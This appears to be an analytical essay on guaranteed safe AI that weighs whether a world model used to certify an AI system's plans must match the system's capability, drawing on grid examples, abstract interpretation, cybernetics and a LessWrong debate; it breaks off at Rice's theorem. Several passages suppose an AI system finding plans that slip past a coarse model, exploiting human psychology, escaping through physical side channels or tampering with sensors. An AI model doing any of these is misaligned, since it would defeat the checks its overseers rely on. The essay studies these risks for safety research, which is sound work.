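# Whether a certifying world model must be as capable as the AI system it certifies

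## What does a world model do when an AI system is certified?

A certifying world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions change the world, which engineers use to check those actions before the system takes them. It is part of a family of safety proposals called guaranteed safe AI. Under these proposals, a powerful AI system can carry out a plan only after someone has proved the plan acceptable, or at least put a limit on the probability that it does harm. Some researchers think a model that can catch a superhuman system's harmful plans would have to be about as capable as the system, and so about as hard to build and to trust. Others think a much cruder model would be enough.

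### From proposal to approval

Advocates often use the electricity grid as their example. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so as a precaution operators keep spare power plants running at part load, often while renewable energy goes to waste. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, put the cost of balancing at over £3 billion a year for Britain's National Grid alone. Dalrymple, who at the time directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argued that AI could run grids with less waste if operators had grounds to trust it. Operators mostly lack such grounds at present. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ARIA funds, works on electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that could together offer as much flexibility as several large power plants. According to the project, grid operators have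 not adopted AI methods for controlling such devices because the methods come without safety guarantees.

Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a power grid tomorrow evening. The schedule would charge the batteries until five, discharge them at seven and keep forty thousand car chargers off until after midnight. Before it takes effect, it goes to the world model, which here is a set of equations for the power on each line, the voltage at each substation and how far demand might differ from the forecast. Together, the equations and the schedule determine a range of voltages for each point on the network.

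The safety specification states precisely, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. In Dalrymple's account, engineers and other experts write it with help from AI, turning requirements such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power into equations. The verifier is the procedure that must establish that the schedule keeps each of these quantities within its limits under all the operating conditions the world model allows. In Dalrymple's scheme, the AI system must supply the proof, and a separate program checks it. The certificate can cover one evening's schedule or a policy, a rule that fixes what the AI system does in each situation it may meet.

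If the proof checks out, the schedule goes to the grid; otherwise, the operators use the controls they already have. A rejected schedule may be dangerous, but it may also be harmless and rejected only because the model was too coarse to show this or the search for a proof ran out of time.

Approval is also conditional, because the proof is about the model, and the real grid may come to differ from it. Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep comparing the model with the grid for as long as the AI system runs.

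Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a similar but simpler arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a "guard" simulates the car's decisions against a model and judges whether the result is safe. Their simplest guard resembles automatic emergency braking, which needs only control laws from a model of vehicle dynamics and a basic sensor such as radar. Engineers can give strong assurance for such a device within a narrow domain, for example forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The device has no information about where the car is going or why, and it sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

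For grids, the scheme is still a research aim. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme at ARIA, the scheme's sponsor, had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models seemed likely to gain the necessary skills soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved that plan's £18 million towards tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and prioritised cybersecurity over physical infrastructure. Ammann also thought countries were less likely than before to agree in time to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

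### The definition

The general scheme comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. World model, safety specification and verifier together make up what is here called the certifier. On their definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe when the three parts produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it and three conditions hold:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
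2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that becomes reliable as computation increases.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, conservatively over-approximates them.

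Most of the dispute about capability concerns the third condition. A model over-approximates when it describes everything that can really happen and possibly some things that cannot, as when a grid model allows electricity demand to jump further in one minute than it ever could. Covering "all potential future effects" is a very large requirement for any model. Limiting it to effects "relevant to the specification" reduces it considerably, though how much depends on the specification. A rule about the voltage at a substation makes far fewer things relevant than a rule against harming people.

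An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions open to the system and O the observations it can receive. A policy takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each next action. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. Put in a state and an action, and out comes a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world is in next. A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy passes if the result lies in a permissible range. For a specification of this type, Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

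The definition does not restrict how developers make the AI system or require anyone to understand its inner workings, so trust in the system depends entirely on the certifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. A level 4 model has been proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, for example by using more rigorous models for its sensors than for the people around it.

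The levels rank world models by the strength of the guarantee they support, not by predictive skill. A black-box simulator at level 1 might well forecast demand better than an audited model at level 3, but it would still support a weaker guarantee because nobody could say in advance where its forecasts would be wrong.

Much of the current literature uses "world model" in a different sense, for the internal representation that a robot or self-driving car learns from data and plans with. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that developers build these models to predict and typically leave out the explicit assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits on which a safety argument depends. A model can also be good enough for a task but not for safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the example of two histories that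 are identical for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. On the grid, the expected savings might be the same on two evenings even though a transformer is close to overheating on one of them.

### Sound without being precise

A model of a machine room might imply that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the temperature then settles at 31, the model's claim is true but far from exact. That claim is still all the verifier needs if the specification forbids temperatures above 60.

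A second model predicts 31 degrees and is usually within a degree, but it misses the one day in a thousand when a fan fails and the room reaches 70. This model is better for planning the cooling budget but worse for certification, because on that one day the verifier would approve a policy that breaks the specification. A certifier is sound if it never approves a harmful policy as safe, provided the model's assumptions are true. Soundness is separate from precision, which is how close the model's predictions are to the real values. A bound is tight if it is close to the true value, and vacuous if it is too loose for the verifier to approve anything useful. A bound of "below 5,000 degrees" is vacuous, though it may be sound.

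Software checking has long used this idea. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, a primer from the École normale supérieure in Paris, explains it through sets. The abstract description of a program is a superset of everything the program can do. If the superset does not touch the forbidden zone, then neither does the program. But the superset may touch the forbidden zone at a point the program never reaches, which causes a false alarm. According to the primer, the description should therefore be sound, precise enough to avoid false alarms and simple enough to compute with. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a description that includes every conceivable behaviour is sound.

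For a world that changes over time, Dalrymple and colleagues state the requirement step by step, by comparing two ways to get a coarse description of the next state. The first lets the world move on one step from a real state and then describes the outcome coarsely. The second describes the starting state coarsely and then lets the coarse model take the step. The second must allow for every outcome the first can produce. If this holds at each step, the coarse model can leave out any amount of detail and still include everything that could really happen.

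### Uncertainty in the model

A world model can represent what its builders do not know in several ways, and they place very different burdens on the builders.

Probability suits cases with good records. If a type of power line fails in one hour out of a thousand, year after year, the model can include that figure and the verifier can calculate with it.

A nondeterministic model lists possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and the verifier must check them all. For example, nobody may know how many households will plug in their cars at six o'clock, especially if the AI system is changing the price they pay. The model can then allow any number from none to all, and the schedule must keep the voltage high enough in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour in general. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable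 and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

A credal set lies between the two. It is a set of probability distributions, with safety judged by the worst of them. Suppose a new type of inverter, the device that connects a battery to the grid, has been in service for only a few months, and the data fit any failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 per hour. The model keeps the whole range. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey the standard mathematics for this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions and an exactly known probability for each transition; a robust one replaces the exact probabilities with a set of them. A later introduction, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), suggests, as one natural choice, the set of all transition probabilities within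 a small distance of the observed averages, and evaluates a policy by its worst result in that set.

Suppose a blackout requires two of the new inverters to fail in the same hour, and they fail independently. The highest failure rate in the set gives a blackout probability of 1/200 × 1/200, or 1 in 40,000. The lowest, 1/1,000, gives 1 in a million. If the specification tolerates 1 in 10,000, the schedule meets it whichever rate in the set is true. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, the schedule is refused even if the true probability is 1 in a million, which would meet the limit.

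The certificate depends on the assumption that the two inverters fail independently. If a single heatwave can knock out both, the probability of a joint failure could be as high as 1 in 200, and the certificate is wrong even though every step of the calculation was right. Using a cautious estimate of the failure rate does not protect against a mistake about how the failures are connected.

### Four meanings of "as capable"

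Whether the world model must match the AI system depends on the kind of match, and people who argue about it have at least four kinds in mind.

| Meaning | What the certifier would need | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction of everything | Forecasts as good as the system's on any subject | Weather, fuel prices, television audiences, the next election |
| Equal prediction of the safety-relevant variables | Forecasts as good as the system's for the quantities in the specification | Voltages and minutes of backup power |
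| Equal skill at searching for plans | The ability to find plans as good as the system's | Devising the evening's schedule from scratch |
| Equal computing power | As much calculation as the system uses | Processor time to check the schedule in every case |

A world model can predict the effects of actions without being good at choosing them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well. A program that contains only the rules predicts the immediate effect of any move perfectly but has no skill in choosing one. Similarly, Ammann's thesis relies on proof certificates that take a computer far less work to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity, somewhat like energy, whose steady decline proves that a system settles down. Finding one for a complicated system may take a powerful AI, but a small program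 can check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models derived from basic physics to require immense resources to produce and verify. Such a model might use more computation than the AI system it certifies and still be unable to plan anything.

The two kinds of prediction are harder to separate. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that a world model need not predict arbitrary properties of the world, or be precise about those it does predict. But a substation's voltage depends on what people do, which in turn depends on nearly everything.

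The parity claim is that a world model that can tell a superhuman system's harmful plans from its harmless ones must be about as capable as that system. Its proponents mainly use "capable" to mean good at prediction, and they doubt that predicting the safety-relevant variables is much easier than predicting the world in general.

The bounding reply holds that certification needs only cautious upper limits on harm, which can be true without being exact. On this view, a world model can contain far less knowledge than the system it certifies, as long as its limits hold for every policy the system might propose and are tight enough for useful policies to be certified.

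## Why might the model have to be as capable as the system?

The case for the parity claim is mostly informal. The clearest version is in 2024 comments on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss new work, about the paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues set out guaranteed safe AI. One critic thought that building an interpretable world model as smart as the AI system was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that the plan does not call for such a model, because the world model only has to be good at predicting the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce.

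### Harm through intermediate variables

The critic doubted that the shorter list of variables would help. An action can affect a safety variable through any number of other variables, so predicting the safety variable may be as hard as predicting the world.

The voltage at a substation depends on how much power people draw. That depends on how many are at home, which depends on the weather, the trains and the football, and perhaps on a rumour of power cuts that has sent people out to plug in their cars early. A harmful plan could act on any of these. A model that predicts the voltage correctly under every possible plan must therefore also predict the trains, the rumour and whatever affects them.

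The critic compared this with predicting text. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose someone wants an interpretable model that does this as well as the best black-box model, and tries to make the task easier by restricting it to scientific papers in lowercase. The critic thought this restricted task was just as hard as the full one. To predict the next word in a paper about enzymes, for example, the model still has to know about enzymes.

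The comparison holds for prediction, but setting a cautious limit can take much less knowledge. On the grid, if each of the forty thousand car chargers draws at most 7 kilowatts, together they draw at most 280 megawatts, whatever rumour is going round. Where car charging is concerned, the trains and the football can affect the voltage only by changing how much the chargers draw, so the model can put its limit on that draw and leave out the earlier causes.

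The critic knew of this approach but thought it helped little. It works only if the harm has to pass through something the builders can limit, and if useful plans stay under that limit. The critic's counterexample was computer code. A model that cannot tell code with an undiscovered security flaw from safe code has to reject all code.

Another hard case comes from the defenders. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. They accept that a robust version would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts in complicated ways. This case has no equivalent of the chargers. Skalse also conceded that the world model will probably have to be very smart for some complex safety properties. The remaining dispute was over how many useful properties are of the easier sort.

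The critic also argued that a weak world model would be worthless, using the example of a hypothetical world model that is fully interpretable but only as smart as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. The critic saw no use for such a model, since anyone who wants GPT-3's abilities can train GPT-3. In the critic's view, a useful world model would have to be smarter than GPT-3 or have a very different mix of abilities. The critic could not imagine a plausible case in which a model greatly extended what people can check without being smart itself.

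Skalse thought that an interpretable GPT-3 would teach researchers a great deal about how to implement thinking, but agreed that it would do little for safety proofs. GPT-3's abilities are wide and shallow, and certification mostly needs abilities that are narrow and deep. So Skalse accepted the critic's second option, that a certifier needs a different profile of abilities. This makes the GPT-3 test rather weak evidence that a certifier must be as capable as the system it certifies. The test shows that a little general ability is not enough for a certifier, but Skalse never claimed that it was.

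### Do the examples face an opponent?

Skalse argued that narrow models can be enough by listing things that people already prove without a complete model of the world. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without predicting how its users will behave. Programmers can prove that a program will finish within a fixed time and memory without predicting its inputs. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate. Skalse also suggested that a detailed computational model of the human body could one day show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and so help to certify an AI system that designs drugs.

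An AI system that searches for the best plan may settle, by design or by accident, on a plan for which the world model is wrong. The strongest evidence among these examples therefore comes from those in which someone is already searching for exceptions and the proof still holds.

Bridges are poor evidence by this standard, even though they have become much safer. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But a calculation that a bridge will survive an earthquake doesn't account for a saboteur, who, unlike an earthquake, can look for weak welds and cut them.

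A proof that a program terminates covers every possible input, including any an adversary might choose. It does not cover an adversary who can alter the program or overheat the processor, and a program that terminates can still print something harmful.

Cryptography is the best of the four because its proofs are about an opponent. A typical theorem states that anyone who could break the protocol with a given amount of computation could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. The person writing the proof does not have to guess what the attacker will try, so the attacker can be far cleverer than they are. Here a small model constrains a much more capable opponent, so the parity claim cannot be true of every safety property. The guarantee still depends on its assumptions. Experts may be wrong about the hard problem, and real attackers often bypass the mathematics,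 for instance by timing a device's calculations or tricking an employee into revealing a password.

The drug example is much weaker. As Skalse says, the model of the body does not exist yet. The AI system would search through enormous numbers of molecules, and Skalse accepts that the system may have learned many things the model does not cover, which could include how a molecule does its damage. To catch every slow or rare poison, the model would also need a great deal of biology that nobody has worked out. It would be narrow, but within its subject it might have to predict about as well as the system that designs the drugs.

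A less ambitious specification can allow a simpler model. In Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the task is to guarantee that a particular virus will not infect a human. The model pairs each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and checks whether the pair could let the virus in. This requires simulating only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius, not the whole body. Because the check covers every pair, a cleverly designed virus can get past it only if the model is wrong about the proteins. The check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and it does not address harms other than infection.

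Skalse also argued that partial knowledge can be enough to be confident about some properties. The chance that a randomly picked building has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but one can still be nearly certain that it has a door and a roof. That confidence depends on the building being picked at random, since an architect who was paid to build a house without a door could do so.

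The critic objected to the examples for a different reason. Engineers can already check bridges and protocols with conventional tools, but the case for building a world model depends on properties that nobody can check today. The critic was happy for AI developers to use conventional tools wherever they work, for example by making an AI system prove that its code leaks no information through side channels. Skalse answered that leaving most of the world out of a model is known to work on a small scale, and asked why it should not work on a medium or large one.

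One possible reason is that the properties people have proved so far are a biased sample. People could prove them because they separate cleanly from everything else. A proof about a cryptographic protocol can leave out its users, but a proof that an AI system will not harm people has to include its users because the rule is about them.

### Restricting what the system can output

The second half of Skalse's reply, about the range of outputs, received less attention in the exchange but may be the stronger. If the grid system can only switch chargers on and off in half-hour slots, it cannot start a rumour. Rumours from other sources still affect the voltage, but the system cannot choose the one that would do most damage. Skalse had restrictions like this in mind when suggesting that developers prove that an AI system will never copy itself to an external computer, communicate outside a trusted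 channel or tamper with a particular sensor. Skalse thought the world model might not need much detail for rules of this kind.

Ammann describes a stricter version, in which the AI system must prove that its solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it has at most one bit of influence over what happens. On the grid, the operators might ask for the cheapest schedule that meets the specification, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. That schedule might still cause harm that the model omits, but the AI system could not have picked it because of that harm.

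Most tasks have more than one acceptable answer, and Ammann's fallback is to limit how much choice the system has among them. This seems to answer the critic for systems that do well-defined work. The limit is harder to apply to more open-ended work, because a system that writes software or negotiates contracts needs a wide range of outputs to be useful. It also depends on a claim about the physical world, that the system can act only through its official outputs.

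### Options that nobody foresaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of research on AI risk, had been arguing for years that such claims are hard to establish. Yudkowsky (2015) names this difficulty in *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on the reference site Arbital. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do.

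The usual reason is that the AI system is smarter than the people watching it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making the same moves. So a model that predicts what a system will choose must be roughly as capable as the system. But a certifier does not need to predict those choices, because the system provides its plan or policy first and the certifier only has to predict the consequences.

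According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, even an agent that is less competent than a human overall can surprise people if it searches among options that humans handle badly. This is a difficulty for both the parity claim and its opponents. By the same reasoning, a world model that equalled the AI system in overall ability might still miss some of the system's plans. Knowledge of the particular mechanisms that a plan uses would matter more than overall capability.

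In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people do not, and they would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is a drawing of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. That person could understand cooling a house with water from the river, but would not see why the machine in the drawing should make the air cold.

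Suppose an 11th-century specification requires a sickroom to stay warm, and the world model covers fires, draughts, ice and river water. A sealed machine full of copper pipes contains none of these, so the model implies that it will not change the temperature. The verifier approves the machine, which cools the room, and the patient freezes. The model's builders could have prevented this by assuming that an unfamiliar machine may have any effect, but the verifier would then have rejected every unfamiliar machine, including the harmless ones.

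Another Arbital page, *Rich domain*, breaks the problem into two conditions. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that:

1. its space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and
2. its known mechanics do not let people easily place absolute bounds against some event occurring or some goal being within reach.

People who give the bounding reply can accept the first condition, but they have to deny the second, at least for the events that the specification forbids. This is probably the best single description of what the two sides disagree about. The first condition can hold without the second. A chess novice cannot foresee a strong program's moves but, as Yudkowsky notes, does know that the program will not reach out and knock over the board. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* is also fairly careful here, saying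 only that strong uncontainability "may" imply that people cannot readily put low upper bounds on an AI's success.

*Rich domain* orders its examples from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through logical chess and Go, to real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. The step from logical to real-world tic-tac-toe is the important one for a certifier. In the logical game, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But a real computer playing the game is a physical object, and Yudkowsky imagines one that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A proof about the logical game would still be correct, but it would not apply to the machine.

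*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 article for MIRI, applies the argument to AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future. People cannot tell whether such a system's outputs will have good consequences by inspecting them, because the consequences depend on the real world, which people do not fully know. The plans people would most want from the system are also ones they could not have made themselves, so those plans will depend on facts the system has discovered and they have not. Yudkowsky argues that if people could work out beforehand all the effects of the system's actions in a domain, the system would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain.

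This argument is about human inspection, and a verifier can check far more cases than a person can. But it checks them against the regularities in its world model, so more checking will not reveal that a plan uses a regularity the model lacks. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest where science is least complete. It is weak for the voltages on a network over one evening, but fairly strong for the human mind, which *AGI Ruin* gives as an example of a domain with many poorly understood effects, such as hypnosis and optical illusions.

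Ammann accepts part of this by limiting the approach to AI systems more capable than those that would significantly help rogue actors do large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This range excludes the air conditioner, or its future equivalent, but not manipulation, because it includes systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anybody would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. In the post, Ammann does not attempt this, but proposes containing these systems so that people do not interact with them directly. Ammann describes the approach as less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and gives electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as examples of a good fit.

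### How much physics is enough?

The problem remains even if the system is restricted to known physics, because people may know the laws of a domain and still be unable to calculate with them. An earlier version of Dalrymple's plan drew this objection from someone with years of experience in quantum chemistry, which calculates the behaviour of molecules and materials from that of their electrons. A supporter had said the world model would need to cover "only" quantum chemistry and the levels above it. The chemist replied that simulating a one-nanometre cube of material, around a hundred atoms, could take hundreds of processor cores several days, and that even then the methods could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor.

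The chemist thought the amount of computation required was itself a reason the model would have to be as capable as the system. People want superhuman AI because they expect it to see patterns that let it avoid brute-force calculation. Suppose it designs a molecular machine whose operation depends on a small force between molecules that the usual approximations leave out. A model that checks the design must represent that force at least as well as the AI system does. The chemist concluded that people would need a superintelligence to interpret what the superintelligence was doing.

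This argument is persuasive for designs that depend on such an effect if the certifier must confirm that the machine will work, but less so if the certifier only has to set a limit on what the machine can do, for example based on how much energy or raw material it has. Whether such a limit would rule out the harms people worry about depends on the machine, and it would be especially unlikely to do so for a self-copying machine that lived on sunlight and air. Also, if no feasible calculation predicts what the material will do, perhaps the AI system cannot design anything with it either.

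### Does a dangerous AI show that a good enough model can exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues make an argument of this sort in response to the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough, even in principle. They point out that in the most worrying scenarios for loss of control, the AI system can make complicated plans and carry them out very reliably. To do this, it must be able to predict the results of its actions. So if AI can be powerful enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

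This is quite a good reply to the claim that accurate models are impossible. A critic cannot easily argue both that the world is too chaotic to model and that an AI system will reliably steer it to a chosen outcome. But the argument has two gaps.

A certifying world model may need to predict outcomes that the AI system does not, because certification happens before the plan starts. The system could carry out a long plan by observing the results and adjusting as it goes. A thermostat works this way. It keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting errors, without forecasting the weather.

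The system's knowledge may also be about the wrong things. A system that is trying to build as many factories as possible needs to predict steel deliveries and construction times. It may be unable to predict accurately how the factories will affect the groundwater, because its goal doesn't depend on that, though the specification might depend on it entirely. Reliable planning is evidence that a system can predict the variables it uses to plan, but those may not be the variables that determine whether people are harmed.

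Even without these gaps, the model that the argument shows to exist is the AI system's own. This in a sense supports parity, since the only model known to be good enough is exactly as capable as the system. But the argument shows only that such a model would be sufficient, and the parity claim is that one is necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues are addressing whether certification is possible, and one can accept everything they say here and still think either that a much cruder model would do or that nothing less than the system's own would.

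Dalrymple and colleagues have two other replies to the complexity objection. One is that the model can include its own chance of being wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only about 37% over a million. ε is hard to justify because it has to hold for the situations that the policy brings about, including ones that have never occurred.

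Their other reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They write that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a specification holds, then presumably nobody can ensure that it holds. This inference is too hasty. Patients trust surgeons without being able to model an operation, because they have grounds for confidence in the surgeon's training and motives. Some approaches to AI safety seek similar grounds for confidence by shaping what the AI system is trying to do. These approaches may fail, but not merely because the world is hard to model.

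If the best available model is inside the AI system, one option is to extract it and use it for certification. The LessWrong critic thought all the interesting work lay in doing this. Researchers call the problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what an AI system has worked out about the world but might not report. The critic thought people could judge most plans for themselves, without a formal definition of harm, if they had access to the important hidden variables, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault when the cameras appear to show it there.

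Skalse was not optimistic about extracting such variables from a black-box model that predicts raw sensory data. He preferred either training a separate model to predict the variables directly or having humans and language models write the world model together in a form that people can read. The critic asked whether a model trained on cases that people can label would still be right in cases that they can't. Skalse proposed using the model for proofs only in situations similar enough to its training data for a statistical guarantee to apply. This is sensible, but an AI system is most useful, and most needs checking, when it proposes something new, which may fall outside those situations.

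## Do theorems about regulators and computation settle the question?

Some researchers have tried to support the parity claim, or something close to it, with mathematical results from cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control in machines and animals, and from the theory of computation. None of these results proves that a certifier must be as capable as the system it certifies. Most of them concern a regulator or checker that must give the best possible answer every time, whereas a certifier may reject any plan it cannot judge.

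### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row. The regulator then chooses a column based on that row, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to minimize the number of different outcomes.

Suppose demand on a grid rises unexpectedly by 0, 10, 20 or 30 megawatts, and the regulator has one battery that can stay idle or supply 10 megawatts.

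| Rise in demand | Battery idle | Battery supplies 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | balanced | 10 MW too much |
| 10 MW | 10 MW short | balanced |
| 20 MW | 20 MW short | 10 MW short |
| 30 MW | 30 MW short | 20 MW short |

The regulator can balance the grid in the top two rows by leaving the battery idle in one and using it in the other. In the bottom two rows, it can make the shortfall 20 megawatts both times. This strategy leaves two outcomes, and no strategy leaves only one, because no column contains the same outcome twice. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, and the two responses together can produce it for at most two of the four. Covering all four disturbances takes at least 4/2 = 2 outcomes.

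With r rows and c columns, at least r/c outcomes remain. In logarithms, this is Ashby's law:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R,

where V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. In the example, two bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves one bit of outcome.

For a certifier, the disturbances are the plans that the AI system might propose. The certifier can cancel any of them by refusing it, so it doesn't need a separate countermove for each plan, a requirement that would seem close to parity with the system. After a refusal, the operators go back to the controls they already have, and the outcome is the same whichever plan the certifier refused. In the table, refusal is a column with the same entry in every row.

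Ashby's proof leaves out tables with repeated entries in a column because they make the regulator's game too easy to be interesting, but the book later gives a version that covers them. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the law becomes V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R. For a refusal column, k is the number of plans, so log k equals V_D and the law no longer constrains V_O.

Ashby illustrates the difference with a fencer and a tortoise. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust with a defence as complex as the attack. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing without distinguishing between them. A certifier that refused every plan would work like the shell, but it would be useless. To approve some plans, a certifier has to distinguish them from others, but it does not have to force them all to the same outcome, since any voltage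 within the limits is acceptable.

This depends on having an acceptable fallback. If a storm has already knocked out two power stations and the existing controls cannot cope, refusing the AI system's rescue plan also ends badly.

### Is every good regulator a model?

A later theorem is better known and bears more directly on world models. In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to argue against trying to control a powerful AI system using only probabilistic predictions of its behaviour. They read the theorem as requiring the controller to share the AI system's structure. The controller would then be at least about as complex as the system and would need checking just as much.

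The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The system is in some state from a set S, the regulator takes an action from a set R, and together they determine an outcome: ψ : R × S → Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which measures how unpredictable they are. They prove that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's state, h : S → R.

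To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome z₂. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In any one state, therefore, all the actions an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome. It could always take the same one of those actions without raising the entropy, and its behaviour would then be a function from states to actions.

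"Model" here means only that function. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper does not strictly show what its title claims. The function can also be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, so a bolted door that stays shut for every visitor would count as a model of its visitors.

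Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer anything. The theorem also uses "good" oddly, to mean that outcomes are predictable, so a controller that blacked out the city every evening would count as optimal. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) likewise reports criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

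Wentworth's repaired version is more relevant to certification. A regulator receives data X and keeps some part of it, M. It then receives further information Y, which determines the problem it faces, and only then acts. Wentworth proves that M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the full probability distribution over the system's state that the data support, if:

1. the regulator has to decide optimally,
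2. the information arrives in stages, so that the regulator must store some of it,
3. storage is costly, so that the regulator keeps as little as optimal decisions allow, and
4. the possible problems are so varied that any difference in the distribution would change the best decision in at least one of them.

This is probably the best formal support for the parity claim, because certification has the same structure: the builders make the world model before the plan arrives. If the plans are varied enough, almost any fact could determine whether some plan is safe, so an optimal certifier must keep all the relevant information. That is close to the LessWrong critic's argument about intermediate variables.

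But a certifier doesn't have to be optimal. It can discard the football fixtures and rely on the 280-megawatt limit for the car chargers, though it will then reject some harmless schedules. Even an optimal certifier of this kind need not match the AI system, because P(S | X) contains only what the builders' own data support, which may be much less than the system has learned.

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem differently, by defining success in a way that looks much more like a safety specification. They start from a set of good states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A regulator is good if that set contains a non-empty region that the regulator and environment together never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but the beliefs may be trivial.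 They also remark that proving that one particular region has this property might be much easier than finding the largest such region. A certifier might therefore find it much easier to approve a modest range of safe operation than to determine exactly where safety ends.

### No procedure can judge every program

Results from the theory of computation seem to pose a greater obstacle, because they apply to every possible procedure. Let P be any set of functions that programs can compute, for example the harmless ones. In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that if some programs compute functions in P and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes is in P.

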